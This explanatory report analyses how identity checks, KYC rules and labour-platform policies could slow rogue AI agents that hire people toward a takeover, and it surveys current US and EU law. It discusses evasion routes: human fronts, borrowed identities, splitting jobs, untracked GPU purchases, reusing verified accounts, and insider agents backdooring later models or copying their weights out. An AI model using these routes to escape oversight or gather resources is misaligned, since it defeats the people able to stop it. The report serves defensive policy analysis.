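# Identity Checks and Platform Rules as a Brake on AI Systems That Recruit Humans for a Takeover

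## What it takes for an AI system to hire people, and where checks can be placed

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over human affairs against the will of the people who live under it. In the workshop talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) uses the word as shorthand for total human disempowerment. In a human-assisted takeover, people do part of the work, whether for money, under threat, out of sympathy or without knowing what it is for. Writers on AI risk have long discussed this possibility. In *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, asked readers for scenarios and gave a classic example. An AI system works out how to design proteins and emails its orders to online laboratories, but still has to find one person it can pay, blackmail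 or fool into mixing the vials.

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, accounts or payments as well as producing text. It can write code, send email and buy things online, but it needs a robot or a person to do physical work such as carrying a box upstairs. Krook (2026) argues in the legal paper *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that agents which hire through labour platforms such as Fiverr and Upwork gain the physical abilities and senses of the people they hire, well before robots have comparable abilities.

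An AI system needs people for more than physical work. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that AI agents are not legal entities, so a lease or a new company needs a person or an existing corporation to sign for it. Verified accounts raise a similar difficulty when a service requires a passport and a live selfie, which an AI system can only borrow or fake. In Krook's example, a user tells an agent to make lots of money, the agent decides on an illegal pyramid scheme, and the people it hires on Fiverr set up the company and organise the meetings.

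Commissioning means getting a person to do a task, from finding and instructing them to paying them and receiving the result. In anonymous commissioning, neither the worker nor the platform can trace the request to a responsible person or organisation. Identity checks and platform rules hinder this by adding friction, meaning any extra cost, delay, or chance of refusal or exposure. But an AI system that persuades someone in private messages, or blackmails them, may never use a labour platform or a payment company, in which case most of these checks would not apply.

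### One errand, from account to photograph

An AI agent might pay a stranger to do a harmless errand, such as taking a current photograph of a building. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) describes a very similar request on RentAHuman, a website where AI agents post paid tasks for people. The request offered ten dollars for a photograph of a glacier with the GPS coordinates left in the file.

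An AI agent that hires people runs on a model, and somebody normally holds an account with the company that serves that model. The company can ask who the account holder is. OpenAI sometimes asks for a copy of a government ID, according to its help article *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, may require a passport, driver's licence or national identity card together with a live selfie, but only for certain capabilities, as ID Tech Wire reported in *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*. The outside firm Persona collects and holds the images, and Anthropic consults those records when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification*. These checks don't apply if someone downloads a model with published weights. If that person runs the model on rented machines, the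 rental company can still ask for a name, but nobody can do so if they use their own machines.

Next the agent needs an account on a labour platform. Krook notes that a user has to hand over card details or a login for this, so the agent usually acts under an existing person's identity, which the platform can ask that person to prove. Upwork, a large freelance marketplace, may ask a client for government ID, a selfie or video meeting, a phone number and confirmation of location. If the client doesn't comply within seven days, Upwork may put the account on hold. If the account keeps working during those seven days, a one-afternoon errand could be finished long before the deadline.

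When the agent posts the task, the platform can also examine the text of the request and the route by which it came in. It could ask whether software or a person is posting, and on whose behalf. RentAHuman already has part of this information, because its servers give each poster an identifier that differs for web sessions, API keys (which let a program send requests directly) and the Model Context Protocol (a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools). Workers don't benefit from this identifier. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of 303 posts had come in by the two software routes, yet the field describing the poster read "human" in 300 of the 303.

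Platforms also check the workers a hirer can choose from. Upwork requires the name on a freelancer's ID to match the name on their withdrawal method and tax forms. These checks don't verify the hirer. The worker can question the hirer, though, and is the only party in the chain who will be at the site in person. A photographer hired to take a picture of a building, for example, can ask who it is for and turn the job down. Whether people offered a ten-dollar job do ask is a separate question.

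Paying by bank transfer or card involves a company that generally knows its customer's legal name. That company can ask where the money came from and question an unusual pattern of small payments to strangers. RentAHuman offers escrow, which holds the money until the hirer accepts the work, or payment in cryptocurrency, according to Dallas Innovates' *‘RentAHuman’ Platform Includes North Texans Who Can Be Rented by AI Agents*. A payment from a private crypto wallet may not involve any company that has asked for the payer's name.

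The photograph then has to get back to the agent. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* describes a photo or location record triggering an automatic payout. A platform that carries the file can inspect it and log who collects it. Mehta and Deshkumar found an automated pipeline that told workers to submit results to a temporary web address outside the platform. In such a case the platform need not handle the result, but the firm that hosts the address could question its customer.

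The agent has to get through every one of these steps, but an investigator needs only one that holds a true name, plus records good enough to connect that name with the photograph. The records are the harder part because they are kept separately. The bank has the cardholder's details, the model company has the conversation and the platform has the job number. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends that organisations log an agent's whole chain of actions, including handoffs, so that investigators can reconstruct the sequence.

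### Four kinds of check

A know-your-customer (KYC) check is a provider's verification of who its customer is, before or during service. Banks are the most familiar example, but when an AI system hires a person for an errand, the relevant providers are those selling payment services or computing power. KYC identifies the customer behind the money or machines, but it doesn't reveal what the errand is. Chan and colleagues observe that when an agent uses a service that requires this kind of authentication, its actions can be traced to the user by default. Many other online services have only a pseudonymous account on record, which may not be traceable to anyone.

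Client verification is a labour platform's check on the party that hires. It is the check closest to the task, since the platform has information about both the client and the job. People easily confuse it with worker verification, and a site can display many badges without having verified any clients. On RentAHuman, the badges that Mehta and Deshkumar describe are on workers' profiles.

An agent identifier is a checkable label that shows which AI agent is acting and who answers for it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes it as a way to link an action to the agent and to its user, developer and deployer (the company that runs the agent for users). Because thousands of people may use the same model at once, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls for identifiers that single out individual running copies. Chan and colleagues compare the link between agent and owner to a car's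 licence plate, which a registry ties to a driver. Their scheme authenticates a person or company, then links that identity to the agent or its actions. It does not require publishing the name, which a trusted intermediary could hold and release when, for example, a court needs it. The November update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to say whether these schemes will be effective or practical at scale.

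Platform rules on automated use govern whether software may post jobs, by which route, how fast and with what disclosure. A programmatic channel lets software, rather than a person at a web page, post tasks to a platform. Chan and colleagues suggest separate channels for agents, partly so that a service could shut off agent traffic during an incident without cutting off human users. But rules on automated use do not establish who is behind the software, and a platform can enforce them only against software it recognises. An agent that operates an ordinary browser looks like a person at a keyboard, which is why Mehta and Deshkumar call their count of software-posted jobs a lower bound.

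### Three kinds of commissioner

The same request for a photograph could come from three quite different sources, and what a successful check turns up depends on which.

A legitimate agent acts within authority that an identifiable person or organisation has given it. Suppose an insurer uses an agent to hire someone to photograph a roof. The insurer can honestly answer every question along the chain and has little reason not to. The checks take time, reduce its privacy somewhat, and occasionally block a legitimate request.

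An agent may also obey a malicious person, such as a burglar who wants to know where the cameras are. An identity check has a true answer here too, but the burglar has every reason to hide it. If a check does reveal the burglar's name, the law can handle the case as usual. Krook finds this case legally straightforward, because a user who orders a crime is liable whether an agent or hired people carry it out, and the user's conversations with the AI system may serve as evidence.

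A rogue agent pursues goals against the intent of its developer and operator. Truthfully naming the people responsible for it would not help it, since they would presumably stop it if they knew. It can carry on under its user's name and hope that nobody looks. Otherwise it has to steal an identity, forge one or find a human front, meaning a person who lends a verified identity, account or signature to someone else. In Krook's pyramid scheme example, the check would correctly identify a user who never intended a crime. On his reading of current law, the user, the developer and the agent would all escape liability, and the hired people would be liable only if they knew. The user's name would still be useful because it leads to someone who can switch the agent off.

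The categories can be hard to tell apart. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. The agent then passes every identity check because it uses its victim's genuine credentials. Mehta and Deshkumar include this among their adversaries as a theoretical case that they did not observe. They did find malicious human operators, but they had only suggestive evidence of agents acting beyond their instructions, because they could not rule out a human behind the posts. Platform operators face the same problem and have less time to investigate.

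### Checks on identity and checks on content

The checks so far concern who is making a request or what route they use. A content check examines the request itself, so it doesn't require knowing the client's identity. For example, a platform can refuse any request for a hundred new email accounts, even from a client whose identity has been verified.

Mehta and Deshkumar tested simple checks of this sort. They wrote seven rules, mostly keyword patterns and thresholds, and ran them over the 303 posts. The rules flagged 52 posts, of which Mehta and Deshkumar count 51 as abusive and one as harmless. But they wrote the rules after labelling those same posts, so the result is weak evidence of how well the rules would work on new ones. The paper's figures also seem inconsistent, since its six classes of abuse add up to 35 posts, not 51. Mehta and Deshkumar expect a careful poster to get round the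 rules by rewording a request or splitting a large job into small ones.

A keyword filter or human moderator would find nothing wrong with the request to photograph the building, because an insurer, a burglar and a rogue agent could all post it in identical words. The danger depends on who wants the picture and what else they are doing, so only a check on the client could help detect it.

Splitting a plan into separate jobs makes it harder to detect. Krook describes a bank robbery in which an agent hires one person to rent a van, another to drive it somewhere, and others to teach the user to shoot and to pick locks. A person could lawfully take any of these jobs without knowing about the others, and a content check that handles posts one at a time will pass them all. An identity check can help without assessing whether a job is suspicious, because it shows that the van and the lock-picking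 lessons have the same client. But this works only when the jobs pass through the same check. Chan and colleagues note that today's login tokens belong to a single service and cannot track an agent across services or link it to the helper agents it creates. An agent identifier that several services recognise could do both. If the jobs are instead posted under four borrowed names on four platforms, neither the identity checks nor the content checks will find anything unusual.

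## How checks could slow a takeover, in theory

A rogue agent can keep running after its developer tries to switch it off only if it has computers that the developer doesn't control. An agent capable of what researchers call autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) could acquire computing power, copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) onto new machines, and adapt to attempts to shut it down. Much of the theory about identity checks and AI takeover comes from arguments about ARA, because an agent without a body or a legal name may need people to get the hardware for it.

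METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, analysed this kind of rogue replication in November 2024 and found no decisive barrier to it. Identity checks could still matter, because they can make replication more expensive and riskier even if they don't prevent it.

Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, argued that if renting a GPU, the type of chip that runs most large AI models, costs a dollar an hour, then an agent that can continuously earn a dollar an hour can pay for another copy of itself, and each copy can do the same. He expected the number of copies to level off eventually, but thought the agents might by then be as hard to get rid of as an endemic virus. He put the chance of an irreversible, gradual loss of control at 60% once an agent can adapt fully, hide and resist shutdown. He left open whether know-your-customer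 (KYC) checks were worth campaigning for.

### Getting hardware without a name

In forum discussions of the same threat, contributors who thought rogue agents would be hard to stop pointed to the many GPUs that nobody tracks, from gaming cards to data-centre chips, and said someone could buy them with hardly any KYC. One contributor had rented three servers the week before, each with eight high-end chips, without going through KYC.

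Sellers that ask questions wouldn't necessarily stop an agent with some money. It could recruit people to buy cards in shops, have intermediaries take delivery of online orders, or get someone to set up a fake AI start-up and order through it. Even if the United States and its allies tightened their rules, the agent would need only a few countries with lax ones. It could then run as dozens or hundreds of separate cells, so police who found one would learn little about the others.

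Other contributors thought that an agent would expose itself by growing. They thought it might be hard to stop an agent from stealing money, but fairly easy to stop it from spending the money on computing power. The agent would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies with far less hardware, while people hunted it. Even the contributor who described how an agent could use hired buyers did not claim that rogue agents could get 5% of the world's GPUs, and thought that the world could shut them out of most of the supply.

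The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they have different amounts of hardware in mind. Rough estimates in the discussion suggest that a very large model would need eight to twenty of those eight-chip servers. An agent could get that many in a handful of orders, so KYC checks would have only a few chances to stop it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, says it is very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on a cluster that nobody monitors. To rival a major AI company, though, the agent would need vastly more servers, which would take many more purchases, deliveries and helpers.

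### Recruitment as one step in a plan

Cybersecurity teams plan their defences with threat matrices, tables that list an attacker's likely steps with countermeasures beside each. A 2026 matrix for rogue agents has six stages: the agent studies its surroundings, evades oversight, gathers resources, copies out its weights, starts running elsewhere and makes itself hard to remove. Recruiting people is part of gathering resources, along with raising money and hijacking other people's computers. Recruits would get the agent past barriers that require a person, such as passing a know-your-customer (KYC) check or opening a crypto account.

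The matrix proposes verified identity on task platforms, software that spots automated access, and an industry-wide refusal to carry certain jobs, whoever posts them, such as passing a KYC check for somebody else. It rates AI systems as partly able to recruit people. In early tests they hired workers through TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, but nobody had shown them doing this at scale and recovering when things went wrong. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on using public information to detect loss of control, counts labour among the resources that a power-seeking agent would accumulate, along with computing power, money, energy and physical infrastructure.

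An agent recruits people to get through identity checks. But if task platforms and payment companies check identities, it has to get through one before it can recruit anybody, so an agent with no money, account or helper could not start recruiting.

In practice an agent may start with some of these. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents that run on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model work on a task for a long time. The files that define such an agent are about 50 kilobytes of text, so it can copy itself easily. Its owner may already have given it a credit card number or left a browser logged in to a payment service. Agents have also tried to earn money through prediction markets, gig work and new crypto tokens. Some have apparently succeeded, though according to the post, hype is very hard to tell from fact here.

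### Why the number of checks matters

Checks can both delay a scheme and expose it. A simple model shows why exposure matters more when the agent needs many people. The model uses invented numbers for illustration, so it does not measure how well actual AI systems do.

Suppose that a rogue agent has to pass an identity check n times to finish its plan. On each attempt it passes with probability p. With probability d the attempt exposes the scheme, so that someone with the power to stop it finds out. Otherwise the attempt simply fails and the agent tries again. These plain failures take time but don't decide anything, so they drop out of the calculation. Of the attempts that do decide something, a share p/(p + d) are passes, and the agent needs n of those before its first exposure. The chance of that is

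$$\left(\frac{p}{p+d}\right)^n$$

If the agent passes half the time (p = 0.5) and one attempt in a hundred exposes it (d = 0.01), its chance of getting five passes before it is exposed is about 91%. That chance falls to about 50% for 35 passes and 14% for 100. A check that barely hinders a plan needing a few passes can therefore seriously hinder one that needs many.

The delay matters much less than the risk of exposure. Passing 100 checks takes about 200 attempts, which could occupy a person for months, but software might make them all at once. Working faster doesn't lower the chance that one attempt exposes the scheme, although the agent might finish before anybody reacts.

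The result depends only on the ratio of d to p.

| Chance of passing (p) | Chance of exposure (d) | Chance of 5 passes | Chance of 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 91% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 62% | under 0.01% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 95% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 99% | 82% |

Cutting the pass rate from 0.5 to 0.1 helps a great deal, even if d, the chance that each attempt exposes the agent, stays the same, because the agent then needs five times as many attempts on average. If d were zero, the agent could keep trying until it got through, however strict the check. A platform that turns away a suspicious client without recording or reporting the attempt therefore loses most of the benefit.

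Identity checks lose most of their effect if an agent can reuse an identity. If one verified identity can commission 20 tasks, the agent has to pass only five checks to commission 100 tasks, and its chance of passing them all rises from 14% to 91%. A platform could cap each identity at four tasks, which would require 25 checks and lower the chance to 61%, but the cap would also hinder an honest company that hires hundreds of people.

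The platform could instead monitor activity after the check. Suppose each task carries a further 0.5% chance of exposure, perhaps because the worker reports it. Over 100 tasks, this multiplies the agent's chance of avoiding exposure by about 0.61, leaving 55% if it reuses identities and 8% if it needs a new one for each task. Reuse also lets an investigator who uncovers one job find the 19 others under the same name.

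### What the model takes for granted

The formula treats attempts as independent, but an AI system would reuse a trick that worked. Suppose the trick is equally likely to carry no risk of exposing the system or a 2% risk on each attempt. The average risk is still 1%, but the chance of 200 passes rises from 13% to 51%, nearly all of it from the case in which the trick carries no risk. Dependence can also help defenders, since a platform that catches one forged passport can search its records for others like it.

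The formula also assumes that exposure ends the scheme. If only one exposure in ten leads anyone to act, d effectively falls to 0.001 and the chance of 100 passes rises to 82%. Closing an account may not be enough. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that systems for tracking an agent's reputation depend on persistent identity, because agents can otherwise come back under a new one. If ten copies of an AI system pursue separate plans, and exposing one doesn't affect the others, the chance that at least one gets its 100 passes is about 77%.

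Finally, the formula assumes that no provider skips the check. If the agent can take 80 of its 100 tasks to a site that checks nobody, it needs only 20 passes and has a 67% chance of getting them all. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, proposes that AI agents hold a registration before they take economically significant actions, and that businesses and platforms verify it. The paper argues that penalties must be severe enough to overcome the incentive to deal anonymously. Training models to identify themselves wouldn't be enough, because some AI companies may not do it and some users may get round it. The record of human offenders gives some evidence of how much activity moves to unchecked providers in practice.

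### Someone willing to lend a name

An agent doesn't need to fool an identity check if a person passes it on the agent's behalf. *Personality Self-Replicators* notes that people may help at any stage, for money, out of misguided ideology, or because an agent has persuaded them. It mentions a young entrepreneur who thought it would be cool to release self-replicating agents into the wild.

Krook's example of persuasion is the English case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told his chatbot companion on the app Replika that he was an assassin and meant to kill the Queen. The chatbot encouraged him, and police later arrested him in the grounds of a royal residence, where he was carrying a crossbow. According to Krook, the judge found that the chatbot's words were part of the reason for the crime. The case shows a conversation contributing to a crime with no bank or labour platform between the two parties,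 but it is not a case of an AI system recruiting someone, because Chail was mentally ill and already had the plan.

In the model, one human front who commissions all 100 tasks reduces n to one and raises the agent's chance to 98%, so a single initial check does almost nothing to stop it. But the tasks themselves still carry a 0.5% risk of exposure each, which brings the chance down to 59%. A willing front is therefore a good argument against relying on verification alone, but a much weaker one against monitoring verified accounts. A bank may well notice a customer who suddenly starts paying a hundred strangers in several cities. To avoid that, the agent would need more fronts, each of whom would also have to pass the check.

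The police can also find and question a front, and how much that person risks depends on the law. Krook proposes strict liability, which doesn't require proof of intent, for users and hired workers where a risk is common knowledge. He also proposes intent-based offences for people who knowingly get round an AI system's safeguards. Such laws would probably raise the amount an agent has to pay someone to lend their name. They would do less to deter someone who helps out of conviction, who is also unlikely to report the agent.

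### An agent that already has authority

An agent needs anonymity only if it has to hide. An AI system with a recognised role in a company could hire people openly, in the company's name and with its money. One contributor to the forum discussions gave the example of NetDragon Websoft, a games company that made a chatbot its chief executive, and argued that such a system could get funds wired by giving orders to employees.

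*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) considers AI companies that hand over parts of their own research to AI agents with access much like an employee's. If such an agent were misaligned, meaning that it had goals its developer didn't intend, it could influence the training of later models so that they were misaligned too or contained hidden backdoors, which the paper calls a misalignment cycle. The agent could do this without hiring anyone or passing an identity check. The paper also quotes an assessment that internal agents plausibly already have "the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments". Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have begun to let outsiders look into this risk by taking part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

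This objection is largely right. Client verification on a labour platform does nothing about sabotage inside an AI company. Some of the forum sceptics thought such sabotage was the more worrying route, because people will deliberately give millions of AI systems work to do, some of it very sensitive.

Identity checks become relevant again when an AI agent tries to copy itself outside its company. *Signals in the Noise* describes a hypothetical agent inside a major AI company that obtains extra computing power through legitimate-looking requests, then uses compromised credentials to copy its weights to an outside cloud service. By the time researchers try to isolate it, several copies are running elsewhere. Once the owner of the credentials cancels them, the copies need accounts or helpers of their own, and any provider that verifies its customers could refuse them.

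An insider that hires people under the company's name also leaves records in the company's accounts, though these help only if someone reads them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that an agent get explicit approval from whoever it acts for before it commits to a high-value or irreversible transaction. That rule could stop the insider from leasing a warehouse, but ten-dollar errands would probably each fall below any sensible threshold for approval.

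### A system that can beat any check

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists capabilities that an AI system would need to cause a loss of control, including deception and autonomous replication. Together, these could allow a system to disable oversight and hide harmful behaviour. A system that good at deception could presumably also produce a convincing fake passport or impersonate someone on a video call. When the 2026 threat matrix appeared, published tests had found that agents consistently failed KYC checks, but many of those tests were a year old or more, and newer systems probably do better.

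In the table, an agent with a 99% chance of passing each check without being exposed has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 checks. Even an agent that passes every check faces some risk outside its control. A hired worker may talk to a journalist, or a bank may compare two records months later. The agent can lower this risk by hiring fewer people, and a more capable system would presumably need fewer because it could do more of the work itself.

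Both changes make checks less effective, so checks would help mainly while AI systems are capable enough to attempt a human-assisted takeover but not to succeed reliably. Nobody knows how long that period will last. Even the sceptics about ARA agreed that a superintelligent system could replicate and evade pursuit. Their doubts were only about models around human level or slightly above it.

### Delay that nobody uses

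Identity checks that delayed a rogue agent by three months would help only if something changed in that time. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) argues that society could plausibly reach a "state of vulnerability" to loss of control, and offers a framework that policymakers could use immediately to reduce the threat. It also warns that unclear definitions could lead people to raise false alarms over lesser events, making them sceptical of the real threat. Labour platforms could easily cause this problem by reporting every odd client as a possible rogue agent. Investigators would soon stop reading the reports, and in the model most exposures would then have no effect.

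The timing of a response matters as much as its likelihood, because a response that might suppress self-replicating agents for a while if it came early might fail entirely if it came late. *The Closing Window* warns that once somebody has released a catastrophically dangerous, self-replicating model, shutting it down could be extraordinarily difficult. Exposing an agent therefore helps most while it still depends on an account that someone can close. *Personality Self-Replicators* recommends that companies plan their responses in advance. Hosting services could look for servers that make frequent calls to AI models, model providers could work out how to block those calls, and financial services could decide when an agent should trigger stricter KYC.

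Governments have done less than this would require. In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have introduced an AI Kill Switch Act aimed at advanced models that have gone rogue, according to thezvi's newsletter *AI #179 Part 2*, but as a bill it doesn't oblige anyone to act on a report from a labour platform.

Delay may have some value even if nobody responds to it. If a rogue agent has to keep up with the leading AI companies to remain a threat, as the sceptics argued, then losing three months to identity checks would put it three months further behind. One reply was that an agent good at hacking could steal the companies' progress. Another contributor worried that the companies might agree to slow down while a rogue agent did not. This contributor guessed that a serious effort to slow AI development might be about 20% less likely to work if powerful AI systems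 were at large. If so, holding such agents back would also give the slowdown more time.

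## What laws and platform rules require today

Governments and platforms already check many identities, mostly to catch money launderers, collect tax, protect shoppers or keep advanced chips out of China. Few of the people who wrote these rules were thinking about AI systems that hire people. When an AI agent pays someone for an errand, a rule could identify the worker, the hirer, the owners of a hiring company, or the agent itself. As of December 2026, banks do the most to prevent anyone from commissioning work anonymously, while labour platforms mostly know who their workers are.

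### Bank accounts and crypto wallets

Anyone who pays a worker from a bank account has given the bank a name. In the United States, the Customer Due Diligence Rule also requires banks to identify the people who own or control a company that wants an account. The rule comes from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury office that fights money laundering.

FinCEN loosened this rule in February 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026), a bank may now check a company's owners only when the company opens its first account, when the bank learns something that casts doubt on earlier information, or when its own risk monitoring calls for a check. So a rogue agent needs a plausible owner once, and the company could then open more accounts at the same bank without a fresh check unless something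 looked wrong. In the model of repeated checks, this kind of reuse helped the agent a lot.

A labour platform that charges a company's card doesn't normally find out who owns the company. An investigator can get the owner's name from the bank, but only if they know which bank to ask and have the legal power to demand it.

The law treats crypto exchanges much like banks. American exchanges have had to run money-laundering checks on their customers for over a decade. Since the end of 2024, exchanges in the European Union have had to send the names of the payer and payee with every transfer to another exchange. But these rules apply to businesses that hold or move crypto for other people, so they don't cover private wallets. If a rogue AI agent pays a photographer from a private wallet, the exchange that later converts the coins into dollars will check only the photographer.

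### Who owns the company

An agent could also hire through a company, as in Krook's pyramid scheme, where people found on Fiverr set one up. In the United States, the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in 2021, briefly required companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. This would have identified the people behind such a company, since beneficial owners are those who exercise substantial control over a company or hold at least 25% of it. The requirement took effect in January 2024 and, according to Mondaq's *The Final Chapter*, covered about 32 million companies.

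Very little of the rule is still in force. After a year of lawsuits, the Treasury stopped enforcing it against American companies in March 2025, which left only about 20,000 foreign companies subject to it. On 11 August 2026, FinCEN announced that the exemption for American companies and American owners was permanent, and that it would delete what Americans had already reported. The final rule took effect three days later. A company formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state still has to report its foreign owners unless another exemption applies. If all its owners are American, it reports only on itself.

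FinCEN justified the change by citing privacy, the burden on business, and its ability to get information about American companies' owners in other ways. A group of state attorneys general has sued to challenge the change. According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, the states want the court to stop the deletion while the case proceeds, and a win for them could restore the reporting duty. The suit doesn't change anyone's obligations in the meantime. A separate New York law doesn't fill the gap, because it applies only to limited liability companies formed outside the United States, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Finalizes BOI Reporting Rule*.

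It is hard to say how much the 2024 rule would have helped against a rogue agent. A beneficial owner has to be a natural person, so an agent running a company through hired helpers could have had it report one of them as the owner. But the rule also required new companies to name whoever filed the registration papers, so investigators would have had the filer's name as well as the supposed owner's. Now a bank is usually the only institution with a legal duty to ask who is behind a new American company, and a company that never opens a bank account may never be asked.

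### Renting computing power

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* proposes applying the banking approach to companies that rent out computers for training and running AI. It asks the US government to work with industry to set a threshold of computing power that captures the riskiest AI development, tell providers what records to keep and which customers to report, build the staff to run the scheme, and persuade other countries to take part. Its main argument for monitoring rented computers rather than chip sales is that a provider can suspend a customer at any time, while a chip is hard to take back once sold.

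That ability to suspend would help against a rogue agent. The threshold would help less, because the scheme is meant to exempt customers who aren't working at the frontier. Running copies of an existing model takes far less computing power than training a new one, so an agent could stay well below the threshold.

In January 2024 the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a broader rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* (2024) adds that the requirement extended to the customers' beneficial owners and to foreign resellers. BIS, the Commerce bureau that handles export controls, compared the proposal with the know-your-customer rules already in force in other industries.

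*Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, a summary of comments by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), pointed out that a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking the American ones for proof too. For each foreign customer, the provider would have had to store a name and address, card or crypto wallet details, a phone number, and the IP address and time of every login. An investigator tracing a rogue agent's server would want roughly the same data. CDT objected to the amount of data and how long providers would keep it. It also argued that the proposal's requirement that providers report some customers who train large AI models conflicted with the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law.

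The Commerce Department's proposed know-your-customer rule for AI cloud services seems to have stalled. It rested on two executive orders, and President Trump revoked the one on AI in January 2025. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws that draws on a copy from March 2025, lists it as not enacted. Commerce does not appear to have finalized or formally withdrawn the rule since.

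It has instead acted through export controls. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence when a supplier knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre abroad that will give companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries remote use of a large amount of computing power. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule's know-your-customer provisions require suppliers to ask whether a data centre's customers have ties to the listed countries. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows a licence is necessary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers may have to look at their customers' customers as well. An earlier rule on chip exports to China, published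 in the Federal Register in January 2026, similarly requires recipients to screen remote users as a licence condition.

A labour platform could borrow the idea that a refusal to answer counts against the customer. The November rule itself would do little to stop a rogue agent, because it concerns a customer's nationality, and an agent renting servers through an American shell company could pass without lying.

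The threshold is also high for a rogue agent, though WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls it notably low for the industry. The rule applies above 12 million in total processing performance, a measure of chip power. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, scores a little under 16,000, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. The forum estimates of eight to twenty servers for a very large model come to 64 to 160 chips, at most about a fifth of the limit.

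The rule may not last in this form. BIS used to advise that its export regulations didn't cover renting out computing power. It also backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it clearer authority, which Congress hasn't passed. WilmerHale therefore doubts that BIS has the legal power for everything in the rule.

### European rules on traders and on AI systems

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online marketplaces to identify businesses before letting them offer anything to consumers in the EU. The marketplace must collect each business's name, address, phone number, email, proof of identity, payment account and any trade register number, and make its best efforts to check that these are reliable. Small marketplaces are exempt.

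On a site that sells services, the freelancer is the trader and the client is the buyer, so the Act doesn't require the platform to collect any of this from the client. EU tax rules also focus on sellers, requiring platforms to collect and report their tax details and earnings. A marketplace could comply fully with both sets of rules without knowing who had posted a job.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing more time for some of the Act's other duties, including one on marking AI-generated content, but it did not propose changing this date, so the duty has probably applied since August.

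It's less clear that the notice would reach a hired worker. Most AI products give it to their own user, who already knows they are using AI. When the user's agent messages a stranger on a freelance site, the stranger needs the notice, but the exchange takes place on a website the AI company doesn't run. Even a proper notice would reveal only that the client is an AI system, not whose it is. A narrower California law, in force since 2019, bans using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to bring about a sale of goods or services. Hiring someone under a false human name might count, though the law's drafters had advertising and political bots in mind.

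A legitimate agent would normally easily comply with disclosure rules, but a rogue agent could ignore them, so a worker who sees no notice can't conclude that the client is human.

### What the freelance platforms check

The platforms' own terms go further than the law, but mainly in what they require of workers. Upwork is the strictest of the big general marketplaces with clients, because it can ask them for proof of identity. It does this only when it sees a reason to, but its name-matching rule for freelancers always applies. Upwork also lets approved software post jobs through a programmatic channel and prohibits other automated use without its permission.

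Fiverr, where freelancers sell fixed-price services, verifies the identity of sellers. Taskrabbit, which sends people to do odd jobs in customers' homes, checks its workers' identities and, in the United States, their criminal records. Buyers on both sites have mostly needed an account and a working payment method. Neither site has offered a general API for hiring, though an agent could still use the ordinary website.

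Automated hiring long predates AI agents. Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in 2005 so that software could send small jobs, such as labelling a picture, to people. Amazon collects identity and tax details from workers, and account and payment details from the requesters who post jobs. It forbids workers to use bots, because requesters are paying for human judgement. Prolific, which supplies participants for research studies, verifies participants with photo ID and a selfie, and lets researchers post studies through software. These companies may have changed their terms during 2026, as agents that hire people became more common.

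| Rule or platform | Worker | Hirer | Owners of a hiring company | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank KYC | Yes, to receive pay | Yes, to send it | Yes; in the US, at the first account | No |
| Crypto exchange KYC | Yes, on cashing out | Only if paying through an exchange | Only if paying through an exchange | No |
| US ownership reports | No | No | Only foreign owners of foreign companies | No |
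| US cloud proposal of 2024 (not in force) | No | Foreign customers renting computers | Yes, for foreign customers | No |
| US chip rule of November 2026 | No | Only ties to listed countries | Only ties to listed countries | No |
| EU trader tracing | Yes, if selling as a business | No | No | No |
| EU AI disclosure | No | No | No | That it is an AI, but not whose |
| Upwork | Yes | When Upwork demands it | Not routinely | No |
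| Fiverr and Taskrabbit | Yes | Mainly payment details | Not routinely | No |
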